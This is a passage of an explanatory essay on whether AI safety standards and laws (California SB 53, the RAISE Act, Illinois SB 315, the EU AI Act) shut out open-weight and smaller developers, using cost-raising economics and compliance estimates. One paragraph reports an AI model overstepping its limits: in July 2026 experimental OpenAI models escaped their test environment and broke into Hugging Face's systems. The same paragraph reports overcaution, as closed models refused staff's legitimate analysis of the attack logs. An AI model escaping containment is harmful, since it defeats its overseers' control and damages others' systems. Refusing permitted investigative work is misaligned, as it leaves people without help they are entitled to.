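# Do AI safety standards exclude open-weight and smaller developers?

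## What are AI safety standards, and whom could they exclude?

An AI safety standard is a shared specification of how developers should test, secure, document or release AI models. Some standards are voluntary and others are legally binding. The companies with the most capable models, chiefly Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (the "leading labs"), were among the first to write safety policies of this kind, and critics see this as a reason to distrust the standards that followed. They say the standards raise competitors' costs, block the release of models that anyone can download, and entrench the firms that shaped them. Supporters reply that advanced models could help people make weapons or break into computer networks, and that people who understand the models have to write the rules.

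In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued that open models could be dangerous. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) reported that people on social media then accused the two companies of advocating regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated firms instead of the public.

### What the standards require

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compares the policies of twelve companies. All twelve include safeguards on the use of deployed models and some oversight of the company's own compliance. Eleven commit the company to protecting its models' weights from theft. Weights are the numerical parameters a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Nine policies require extra safeguards only when a model reaches a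 capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. Nine policies, though not exactly the same ones, commit the company to holding back a model whose safeguards are not ready.

Legislators have also added duties, such as the requirement in California's Senate Bill 53 that large developers report serious safety incidents to the state. To meet a demanding standard, a developer must test its models before release, guard the weights, report incidents, let outsiders audit its work and monitor the models after release. All of this takes staff and money, and monitoring also requires a continuing connection between the developer and the copies in use.

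Such requirements reach developers by three routes. First, companies can agree on them privately. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies, and METR counts four that joined later. Second, a legislature can write a general duty into law and leave the detail to a standard. The EU's AI Act works partly in this way. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that signs it gains a recognised way to show that it meets the Act's duties, and must define tiers of risk by what a model can do. Third, a government can write the rules itself, as California did, though its statute still leaves much of the content to the company. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework but can define its own thresholds. The route matters legally because Articles 101 and 102 of the EU treaty, on anticompetitive agreements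 and abuse of dominance, address the conduct of companies.

### Why downloadable weights matter for competition

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model through an app or a programming interface (API), usually for a fee per token (a word or piece of a word). The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so others can download, run and modify them. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires more than published weights, including an account of the training data. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the required account.

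Open weights matter for competition because they let other firms use a model without paying to train it. *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of a 2024 report by the US Commerce Department agency NTIA, explains that an AI model costs a great deal to train and little to copy. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, cost around $100 million to train. Markets for such goods tend towards a few large sellers, because the leading firm can spend its income on improving its product and pull further ahead.

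Open-weight models make entry easier, at least into the market for products built on models. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a yearly survey by the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures, reports that the travel company Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba, and that the coding company Cursor used Qwen as the base for its own model. Neither company had to train a model from scratch. The supplier also can't cut off access to a model once a company has downloaded it, as it could with a closed model.

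Open weights also give users more choice. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), by Hrant Kostanyan of the AI company Reflection, compares using a closed model to renting and using an open one to owning. Kostanyan's best example is from July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's staff tried to reconstruct the attack by having leading closed models analyse the logs, but the models' safeguards treated the work as hacking and blocked it. The staff then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Reflection signed an open letter in favour of open weights that same month, so Kostanyan is a party to the dispute.

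The effect on price is less clear. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open-weight models can set the price without winning market share. Yet US companies pay an average of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones, according to Menlo's 2026 survey, cited by 岳 (2026) in a Chinese business newspaper article, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. Buyers would be unlikely to pay five times as much for closed models if open ones tightly capped their prices. The cap probably holds only where an open model is good enough. That may still be a large part of the market, since most corporate work does not need the most capable model, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The averages also mix models of very different sizes, and the price difference is smaller among top models. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as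 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

Open weights benefit researchers, who need access to a model's weights to answer some questions about it, including questions about its safety, and whose universities cannot afford to train large models themselves. NTIA listed this among the advantages in 2024 but was cautious about the overall case for open weights. It expected them to make the market for applications more competitive but thought they were unlikely to change much among the makers of the most advanced models, where computing power is the constraint. It also warned that having many downloadable models could make the market seem more competitive than it is.

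### The market in late 2026

Spending on AI models is still highly concentrated. A widely repeated figure is that three providers account for 88% of US enterprises' use of AI models through APIs. The World Economic Forum published it in September 2026, but it comes from Tully and colleagues in December 2025 and is the sum of their estimates for Anthropic (40%), OpenAI (27%) and Google (21%). They asked 495 decision-makers at US companies what share of their company's AI work ran on each model, weighted the answers by the scale of each business and compared the results with public financial reports. The 88% therefore approximates the three providers' share of spending, although Tully and colleagues call it usage.

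Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), published in November, gives newer estimates of 55% for Anthropic, 31% for OpenAI and 9% for Google, or 95% together. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which it ranks first. eMarketer's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reported that a survey of 100 chief information officers by another venture firm, a16z, put OpenAI first with 56% of spending. Those officers expected the same three companies to hold a combined 89% in 2026, so the surveys differ on which company leads but show similar concentration. Customers do spread their business among these few companies. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* reported that 81% of enterprises were using or testing three or more families of models.

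Open models have only 4% of enterprise spending on models but 19% of the tokens, by Menlo Ventures' estimate. Price accounts for almost the whole difference. With the average prices above, the open models' share of spending should be

(0.19 × $0.13) ÷ (0.19 × $0.13 + 0.81 × $0.70) ≈ 4%.

The 19% figure better indicates how much work a restrictive standard would disrupt. The 4% figure is closer to the income open-weight developers would have to use to pay for compliance, though some of it goes to the firms that host the models.

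How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones depends on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a general index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. On its own general index, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

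The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) puts the strongest open-weight model level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a gap of four to seven months in summer 2026, using different tests and an earlier model. Labs may have reached any of these levels sooner with models they kept private.

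Because open-weight models lag closed ones by only a few months, they are close substitutes for all but the newest closed models. A standard that kept them off the market would take a real alternative away from buyers. But the short lag also means that a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model is likely to turn up in a downloadable one within the year. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants more American open-weight models but concedes that users can often remove the safeguards and that the developer cannot recall a downloaded copy.

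Many open-weight developers are not small firms. Chinese models account for 89% of US enterprise spending on open models, 岳 reports, with Kimi alone at 61%. A year earlier, Tully and colleagues had put Chinese models at roughly a tenth of enterprise use of open models. In July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight, and Axios names Tencent and Xiaomi, two of China's largest technology companies, among their makers. In the United States, Amazon and Meta publish weights. A start-up may well keep its only model closed because it has nothing else to sell.

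### Three complaints in one

The critics' charge therefore combines complaints that may fall on quite different companies.

Cost is the most familiar way a safety standard can exclude developers. Suppose a government, without any help from industry, requires an annual outside audit. A twenty-person start-up that sells access to a closed model could pass the audit but may still have to close, because the audit costs it about as much as it costs Google and it has a tiny fraction of Google's revenue.

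A standard can also require something that an open-weight release cannot provide. In October 2026 Meta released a closed model, Muse Wonder, and three days later, as Patience reports, the weights of another, Muse Spark Open. If a standard required developers to be able to withdraw a model from every user, Meta could comply for Muse Wonder but not for Muse Spark Open, however much it spent. An exemption for small firms would not help Meta.

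A standard may also disadvantage a developer that can afford and meet it, if competitors governed by the same standard control it. For example, a well-funded developer of closed models might pass every test at little expense. But if three of its rivals run the committee that sets the tests, they know of each change months before the developer does and can plan their releases accordingly.

Only this last complaint is about regulatory capture in the strict sense, though people often use the phrase for all three. Capture concerns whom a rule serves. Competition lawyers would ask about foreclosure, which means denying competitors effective access to a market or making it much harder for them to compete there. Capture and foreclosure can each occur without the other. For example, a conscientious regulator may write an audit rule that drives start-ups out, and an industry may capture its regulator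 to get weak rules, which do little to keep newcomers away.

Competition authorities were worried about exclusion in AI before safety standards became the issue. In *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*, Vestager, Cardell and colleagues (2024) warned on behalf of the EU, British and American authorities that firms with market power could use exclusionary tactics to deepen their advantage. The dangers they listed were control of chips and other scarce inputs, the reach of existing platforms, and partnerships between large firms and newcomers. They did not discuss safety standards, and came about as close as they did to the subject when they promised to scrutinize any claim that making AI products work together would mean sacrificing privacy or security.

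## How can a safety standard raise rivals' costs?

A company may benefit from a rule it has to pay for if the rule also raises its competitors' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. Predatory pricing is risky because the large firm loses money faster than its smaller competitors and may not win it back later. Raising competitors' costs makes them sell less or charge more straight away, so the large firm needs no cash reserve and can profit even if nobody leaves the market.

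Firms can raise their rivals' costs in many ways. In 1914 the aluminium producer Alcoa allegedly contracted with electricity companies to withhold power from its competitors, which *Exclusion and Antitrust* treats as a classic example. Salop and Scheffman's list of methods includes advertising wars, exclusive contracts with shops and product standards. They observe that a mandatory standard may exclude competitors at almost no cost to the firm that wanted it.

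### Why a firm may welcome a cost it also bears

The less obvious case is a standard that also raises the large firm's costs. Salop and Scheffman imagine a market with one large firm and many small ones that take the market price as given. At any price, the large firm can sell the amount customers want minus the amount the small firms supply, which economists call its residual demand.

If a new rule makes each unit more expensive for small firms to produce, they supply less at every price. This leaves more customers for the large firm, which can then sell its old output at a higher price. The rule also raises the large firm's average cost. Profit is output times the gap between price and average cost, so the large firm gains if the price of its old output rises by more than its average cost does. In the model, this price rise is the upward shift in the firm's residual demand. Scheffman and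 Higgins, in *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, add that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a firm that doesn't meet it might still gain by changing its output.

How far the price rises depends on how customers and small firms respond. If the rule adds ΔMC to the small firms' cost of producing one more unit, and the large firm keeps its output constant, the price rises by

Δp = ΔMC ÷ (1 + e ÷ ((1 − s) × f)).

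Here s is the large firm's market share, e is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and f is the percentage by which the small firms increase their supply in response to the same rise. With s = 0.5, e = 1 and f = 2, a rule that adds €1 to the small firms' unit cost raises the price by 50 cents. The large firm gains if the rule raises its own average cost by less than 50 cents. If customers would stop buying at a higher price, e is very large, so the price barely rises and the strategy fails.

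Whether a company gains from a standard that raises costs also depends on how similar its product is to its competitors'. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models competition between companies that build products on a language model, using a standard formula in which γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With two companies, the formula implies that one gains when the other's unit cost rises by more than 2/γ times as much as its own. That threshold is four times as much at γ = 0.5 and a little over twice as much for nearly identical products. Open-weight models are close substitutes for all but the newest closed ones, so their developers are the kind of competitor whose costs a closed lab would most like to see rise. But an equal increase in unit costs hurts both companies in this model, and Tsoy finds that a strict minimum level of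 safety lowers profits throughout the supply chain and might even drive out the language model's supplier.

### Unit costs, fixed costs and outright bars

A filter that checks every answer a model gives adds a per-unit cost, because the developer pays for it each time someone uses the model. Such a cost favours a large developer only if it is higher for its competitors. Salop and Scheffman give the example of American coal mining, where an industry-wide wage agreement cost small mines more than large ones because the small mines relied more on labour. A leading lab might have a similar advantage if it had already built a cheaper filter than the ones its competitors had to run.

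Most of the duties in a safety standard, such as outside audits, impose fixed costs, which do not grow with the number of customers. A fixed cost does not change a firm's most profitable price, so it benefits the large firm only if a competitor leaves the market or decides not to enter. The gain can then be big enough to justify a cost that falls equally on every firm. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, show that a firm can profit by raising everyone's fixed costs even if its own rise more than its competitors', and even if it is the less efficient producer.

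A firm can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule drives out its rival. In a textbook example, two identical firms with no fixed costs face a straight-line demand curve, and each chooses how much to produce. Either firm would earn 2.25 times its current profit if it had the market to itself. If a rule then costs each firm slightly more than its current profit, the market can no longer support both. One leaves, and the other ends up with about 25% more profit than before, even after paying the cost of the rule. Hviid and Olczak argue that a firm planning to leave would not have pushed for the rule. Its competitor therefore expects it to stay, and leaves. They conclude that officials should be wary when companies seem to argue against their own narrow interests.

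A standard that bans a way of doing business is more drastic than one that raises its costs, because a firm can't comply by spending more. A requirement that developers be able to withdraw a model from every user bans open-weight release in this way. Salop and Scheffman's condition is also easiest to meet here, because a lab that already keeps its weights private pays almost nothing extra to comply, so even a tiny rise in the price it can charge would leave it better off.

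### An illustrative calculation

As a hypothetical example, suppose a standard costs every developer €10m a year in compliance. An incumbent has revenue of €10bn, and a challenger has revenue of €50m and a 10% profit margin before that cost. Compliance takes 0.1% of the incumbent's revenue and 20% of the challenger's, turning the challenger's €5m profit into a €5m loss. At the same margin, the challenger would need €100m in revenue to break even. Investors might fund its losses until then, but suppose they don't and it closes.

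The incumbent has also spent €10m, so it gains only if it picks up enough of the challenger's customers. If it keeps 60 cents of each extra euro of sales after the cost of serving them, it needs

€10m ÷ 0.6 ≈ €16.7m

of new revenue to break even. It therefore profits if it wins more than a third of the challenger's €50m. If the other customers go to a different developer, or stop buying, it has paid to help someone else.

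Exclusion is less profitable with three incumbents. Together they pay €30m, which equals 60% of the challenger's entire revenue, so they would have to win every customer to break even. But if the same standard closes five such challengers, there is €250m of revenue to share, and the three incumbents come out ahead if they win more than 20% of it. Exclusion therefore pays when a rule removes many competitors or when few incumbents bear the cost, but it is a poor investment against a single small firm.

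That calculation holds prices constant, so it omits a potentially larger gain from raising them. On revenue of €10bn, a price increase of 0.1% brings in €10m. An incumbent that could raise its prices by slightly more than that without losing sales would profit from the standard even if it won none of the challenger's customers. In *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, Krattenmaker and Salop (1986) proposed that the legal test for exclusion should be whether the competitors' cost disadvantage lets the firm raise its price.

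Whether excluding a rival raises prices depends on who remains in the market. R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that leading AI developers have a motive to seek burdensome rules because competition threatens their profits. As evidence, it points out that the technical lead has alternated between five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. That competition also makes excluding a rival less likely to raise prices. While several strong companies are undercutting each other, the loss of one €50m challenger will not allow any of them to charge more, though the loss of every open-weight model might.

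A standard can also harm competitors without harming customers. In *Cost-Raising Strategies*, Salop and Scheffman (1986) found that, in theory, the price usually rises and small firms lose, but either effect can reverse. The price can fall in unusual cases, and small firms' profits can rise if the price increases by more than their average costs. In the second case, all the producers benefit at their customers' expense, so a regulator that relied only on complaints from small developers would miss the harm.

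### When a standard helps the challenger

Salop and Scheffman acknowledged in 1983 that a strategy that raises rivals' costs may also increase demand, in which case customers may be better off even at a higher price. A safety standard could realistically have this effect, and an unknown firm may gain the most. A hospital choosing between a famous lab and a start-up has little to go on except reputation. A certificate the hospital trusts gives it the same kind of evidence about both, which helps the start-up more because the hospital would have considered the famous lab anyway.

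In the example, suppose certification brings the challenger new customers and it also keeps 60 cents of each extra euro. About €8.3m of new revenue would cover its €5m loss. About €16.7m, which would raise its revenue by a third, would restore the profit it made without the standard, and any more would leave it better off than before.

A standard can also replace costs that the challenger already bears. Suppose twenty large customers each insist on their own audit of the challenger's model, at €0.6m per audit, so the challenger spends €12m in all. If all twenty accept one €10m certificate instead, the challenger saves €2m and its profit rises from €5m to €7m, whereas the same standard forced it to close in the first version of the example. The incumbent may save money too, but the saving matters less to a firm two hundred times the size.

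This depends on what customers do with the certificate. If they keep their own audits too, the challenger has another €10m to pay. R Street would have private companies compete to provide certification, much as credit-rating agencies do, arguing that a certifier whose assurances proved unreliable would lose business. That might keep certifiers honest, but it could undo the saving if different customers asked for different certificates. A single standard with legal recognition like that of the EU's Code of Practice could avoid the duplication, but whoever controls it would have more power to exclude.

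### Why sincere advocates and self-interested firms back the same rule

The cost model explains why a firm might want a rule, but not why a government would adopt it. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually obtained by an industry rather than forced on it, and is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He reasoned that an industry with political influence will often prefer limits on entry to government money, because new firms would come in and share the money. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

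Voters tolerate such rules because each of them loses too little to make learning about the rules worthwhile. The industry has far more at stake and can offer politicians votes and funds. Its members still have to organise, and each would like the others to pay for the campaign, but Stigler thought that a concentrated industry could put more money into campaigning. By this reasoning, the leading labs should find it easy to organise because there are so few of them. But Stigler also thought that small firms typically have more political influence than their market share would give them. When the government shared out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%.

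Stigler also examined the limits on truck size and weight that every American state had in the early 1930s. These limits protected the roads, but also protected the railways from a new competitor. Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served one railway station but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the 48 states, the limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railways carried goods over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. Both commercial interests and concern for the roads therefore seem to have shaped the rules. Stigler's other main test, on occupational licensing, gave weaker results, as he acknowledged.

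Stigler's article became the standard reference on regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies the idea to AI and identifies three features that make the industry prone to capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. It also accepts that regulation can be worthwhile. An essay that ProMarket published for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article rejects the article's central thesis. It argues that regulations arise in many ways and that it nearly always matters a great deal whether regulators believe a rule will do good.

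In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist and then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), showed how such beliefs fit into the theory. His example was laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support them on moral grounds. Bootleggers support them because they can sell illegal alcohol while the legal sellers are shut. The two groups need not cooperate or even like each other. The Baptists give politicians a public reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers have the money to help get it passed.

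The two groups want different things from the law, which gives a way to look for the bootleggers' influence. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, written sixteen years later, Yandle observes that the advocates care about the principle of a rule while the firms care about its details. Bootleggers would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, but never a ban on drinking it. Yandle is most suspicious of rules that prescribe a particular technology instead of a result. In 1977 the US Congress required every new coal-fired power plant to install exhaust-cleaning scrubbers, even if the plant burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the law. So did producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, who would have lost customers if plants could have cut pollution by switching to cleaner western coal. In AI, the equivalent would be a standard that aimed to stop people from using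 models to make weapons, but required developers to serve the models through an API.

R Street casts safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading AI companies as the bootleggers. It accepts that many of the advocates are sincere, but says the result is the same as if the industry had lobbied for the law directly. That claim goes too far, because the result of the calculation above depended on how many challengers the standard forced to close and whether customers accepted the certificate, not on anyone's motives.

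Looking back after twenty years, Scheffman and Higgins found no convincing evidence that firms had often harmed competition by raising rivals' costs, except by using the government or the courts. That exception covers safety standards with the force of law. But they also warn against inferring harm from intent, a lesson Scheffman learned as a young economist at the FTC. The agency suspected the eight largest US oil companies of buying up crude oil to drive up its price and squeeze independent petrol sellers. The companies' documents contained hints of plans to shut out the independents. But the independents were gaining market share at the time, largely because the big companies were selling them more and more of their surplus petrol.

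## How much does compliance cost developers of different sizes?

The €10m standard in the calculation above put the challenger out of business only because it applied to a firm with €50m in revenue. The US state laws on advanced AI exempt firms of that size from their most expensive requirements. The EU's AI Act may not, because it classifies developers of general-purpose models by the computing power they use, not by their revenue.

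### Whom the laws cover

Three US states have passed laws about catastrophic risks from AI: California (*California SB 53*, 2025), New York (the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) and Illinois (the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315). All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), and a frontier developer as anyone who trains one. A frontier developer is "large" if its revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500m in the previous calendar year. Under SB 53, large frontier developers bear most of the duties.

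The EU has no revenue threshold for models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, a model is presumed under the AI Act to pose "systemic risk", and its developer has further duties. The developer can contest this presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

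| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act, models only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tier | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | More than about 10²³ operations |
| Lower-tier duties | Short public report on each model; serious incidents reported within 15 days | Same report; incidents within 72 hours | Same report; incidents within 72 hours | Technical documentation; information for firms building on the model; copyright policy; summary of training data |
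| Upper tier | Also more than $500m revenue | Same | Same | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation |
| Extra duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish risk assessments; report regularly on risks from internal use | Same, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | Same as California, plus a yearly independent audit | Evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft and attack |
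| Extra duties start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025 |

The state laws require very little of developers in the lower tier. The public report has seven items, including the developer's website, the model's release date and the languages it supports. A developer can put these in the documentation it already publishes with a model. Frontier developers below $500m must also report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But the fines in New York's main penalty clause, up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones, apply only to large developers. California's penalty of up to $1m per violation also applies only to large developers, according to a California Legislature bill analysis.

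Earlier drafts of the California and New York laws were broader and stricter. SB 53's revenue threshold was raised from $100m to $500m, and a requirement for independent audits from 2030 was dropped, both to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. New York's original bill had no revenue test and covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100m of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the legislature then adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines, which had been $10m and $30m.

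The exemptions could also shrink again. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but said these companies' models might later pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

### Which developers fall on each side

OpenAI and Anthropic are clearly in the upper tier. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* lists ChatGPT and Claude as examples of models whose developers SB 315 covers. Google, Amazon and Meta far exceed the revenue threshold, so any of them that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has the full set of duties, whether or not it publishes the weights. A small lab also counts as large if a company with enough revenue controls it.

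A well-funded challenger may fall below the $500m revenue threshold, because investors' money is not revenue. Reflection, the open-weight developer whose employee wrote the World Economic Forum article, raised $2bn in October 2025. If it trained a frontier model while its revenue was below $500m, it would only have to file the short report and incident reports and be honest about its risks. New York's original test was based on training spending. A company with $2bn can easily spend $100m on training, so under that test Reflection would have faced much the same rules as OpenAI.

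The computing thresholds are easier to interpret in dollars. Suppose a developer rents Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour and gets 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second from each. Then 10²⁶ operations cost

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $140m.

On the same assumptions, training a model costs about $14m at the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ and about $140,000 at its lower threshold of 10²³. Staff and failed experiments cost extra, while newer chips should lower the price. So only a rich company can train a model large enough for the state laws to cover, but a company with €50m in revenue and some outside investment could train one that crosses the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

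An efficient developer can compete with the leading labs and still have far fewer obligations under a rule based on computing power. DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight developer, reported in December 2024 that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's upper threshold. More recent models have probably used more computing power.

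Companies that build on other developers' models mostly fall outside the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a firm is not a frontier developer if it only uses, hosts, licenses or builds applications on someone else's model. Airbnb's use of Qwen, for example, would not make it a frontier developer.

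Cursor is a harder case because it trained its own model on top of another company's open-weight model. California's count of operations includes both the original training run and any later fine-tuning. Taken literally, this means that a start-up that slightly adjusted a downloaded 10²⁶-operation model would have a frontier model. However, the statute defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, which suggests that another company's training run should not count. The second reading seems better, since the first would make hobbyists frontier developers. Even on the first reading, a fine-tuner with less than $500m in revenue would be in the lower tier.

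The EU addresses fine-tuning more explicitly. A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission expects few companies to reach this level at present, and its *General FAQ* calls such cases exceptional. If the original model posed no systemic risk, the new provider must document only its own changes. If it did, the new provider also takes on the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission.

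The rule is stricter for a company that can neither find out nor estimate how much computing power was used to train the original model. For a systemic-risk model, the threshold then becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations, regardless of how much computing power was actually used. If the original took 10²⁶ operations, this cuts what the company can spend on fine-tuning before reaching the threshold from about $46m to about $4.6m at the prices above. Fine-tuners therefore depend on the original developers to disclose their training compute, which many prefer to keep secret.

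### What the 2026 reform did for smaller firms in Europe

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to reduce the cost of compliance. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends several concessions for small and medium-sized firms to "small mid-caps". Small mid-caps have fewer than 750 employees and no more than about €150m in turnover, according to *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) by ACT, a trade association that lobbied for the change.

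Most of this relief concerns high-risk AI systems, which are applications in sensitive areas such as recruitment or medical devices. For example, small mid-caps may submit simplified technical documentation for these systems, and the main duties for them will start only in December 2027 or August 2028. A start-up that trains a general-purpose model benefits less, because the model tiers depend on computing power rather than company size.

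The difference is clearest in the fines. Under the Act's general rules, the maximum for many breaches is €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The reform changed "higher" to "lower" for small mid-caps, as the Act already did for smaller firms. A developer with 400 employees and €100m in turnover would now risk at most €3m for breaking the rules on high-risk systems. But the reform did not amend the separate article that sets fines for providers of general-purpose models. The maximum there is still the higher amount, so the same developer would risk €15m, or 15% of its turnover, while a company with €10bn in turnover would risk 3%. The Commission would be unlikely to impose the maximum on a small firm for a minor breach, but a cautious investor might still take that maximum into account.

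### Estimates of the direct cost

*EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023), by the non-profit The Future Society, estimated the cost of complying with the EU's rules for general-purpose models as a share of the total investment in a model. It used the strictest requirements then under negotiation, which came from the European Parliament. For models trained with between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, it put compliance at 0.07% to 1.34% of that investment and called the cost negligible. For a model that cost as much as GPT-4, around $100m, that would be $70,000 to $1.34m.

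The Future Society used the estimate to argue for stricter rules, so it had an interest in a low figure, although it says its assumptions tended to overstate the cost. It finished the work in December 2023, before the final Act and long before the Code of Practice filled in the details.

The higher percentage presumably belongs to the smaller models, since the cost of documenting and testing a model does not fall a hundredfold when the cost of training does. The conclusion is therefore more secure for large developers. If the true costs were ten times higher, they would be 0.7% of the investment in the largest models, which a leading lab would hardly notice, but over 13% for the smallest. Share of investment is also a poor guide to whether a company can pay. At the 1.34% rate, a start-up that had invested $50m in a model and had no revenue yet would have to spend $670,000 on compliance.

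The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment can't be used to estimate costs for general-purpose models, because the Commission's original proposal had no rules for them. It estimated that a high-risk system worth about €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 to verify. The total is 5% to 9% of the system's value, a much larger share than The Future Society found for models. The two findings are consistent if compliance costs are largely fixed, because €10,000 is about 6% of the value of a €170,000 product but only about 0.01% of the value of a $100m one.

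The audits in Illinois could be expensive, but nobody can yet say what they will cost because the requirement starts in 2028. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial interest in the developer, must see all the material it reasonably needs, and must assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Few firms are likely to qualify at first, which may raise the price. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has a similar requirement.

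The revenue threshold nevertheless limits the burden. Even if the audit and the other upper-tier duties cost $10m a year, they would take at most 2% of a large developer's revenue, because every large developer had more than $500m the year before. For the €50m challenger in the earlier example, the same sum was 20%. A 2% cost would take a fifth of the profit of a company with a 10% margin, but it would not usually put the company out of business.

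A threshold can also discourage growth, because a developer bears the full cost of compliance as soon as its sales exceed $500m. If it keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar of sales, as before, and compliance costs $10m, it would be worse off with $505m in sales than with $499m, but better off above about $516m. A fast-growing AI company could pass through that range in a few weeks.

New York also requires large developers to pay the state's costs of running the law in "pro rata shares". The effect of this fee is harder to predict because the Act does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue. If ten developers split a $10m bill equally, each would pay $1m, which is 0.2% of a company's revenue if it earns $500m and 0.01% if it earns $10bn. If the shares were based on revenue, both companies would pay the same percentage.

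The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates only the biggest online platforms, offers a rough example of how a compliance cost that would ruin most start-ups can be a trivial share of a very large company's revenue. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* reports that Meta devoted 590,000 engineering hours to complying with the act, the equivalent of 355 full-time engineers for a year. ITIF, an American think tank opposed to such laws, presents this as evidence of a heavy burden. But even at $500,000 per engineer, the work would cost about $180m, or roughly 0.1% of Meta's 2024 revenue of some $165bn. Because the act regulates competition rather than safety, the hours are no guide to the cost of testing a model.

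### Costs that reach exempt firms

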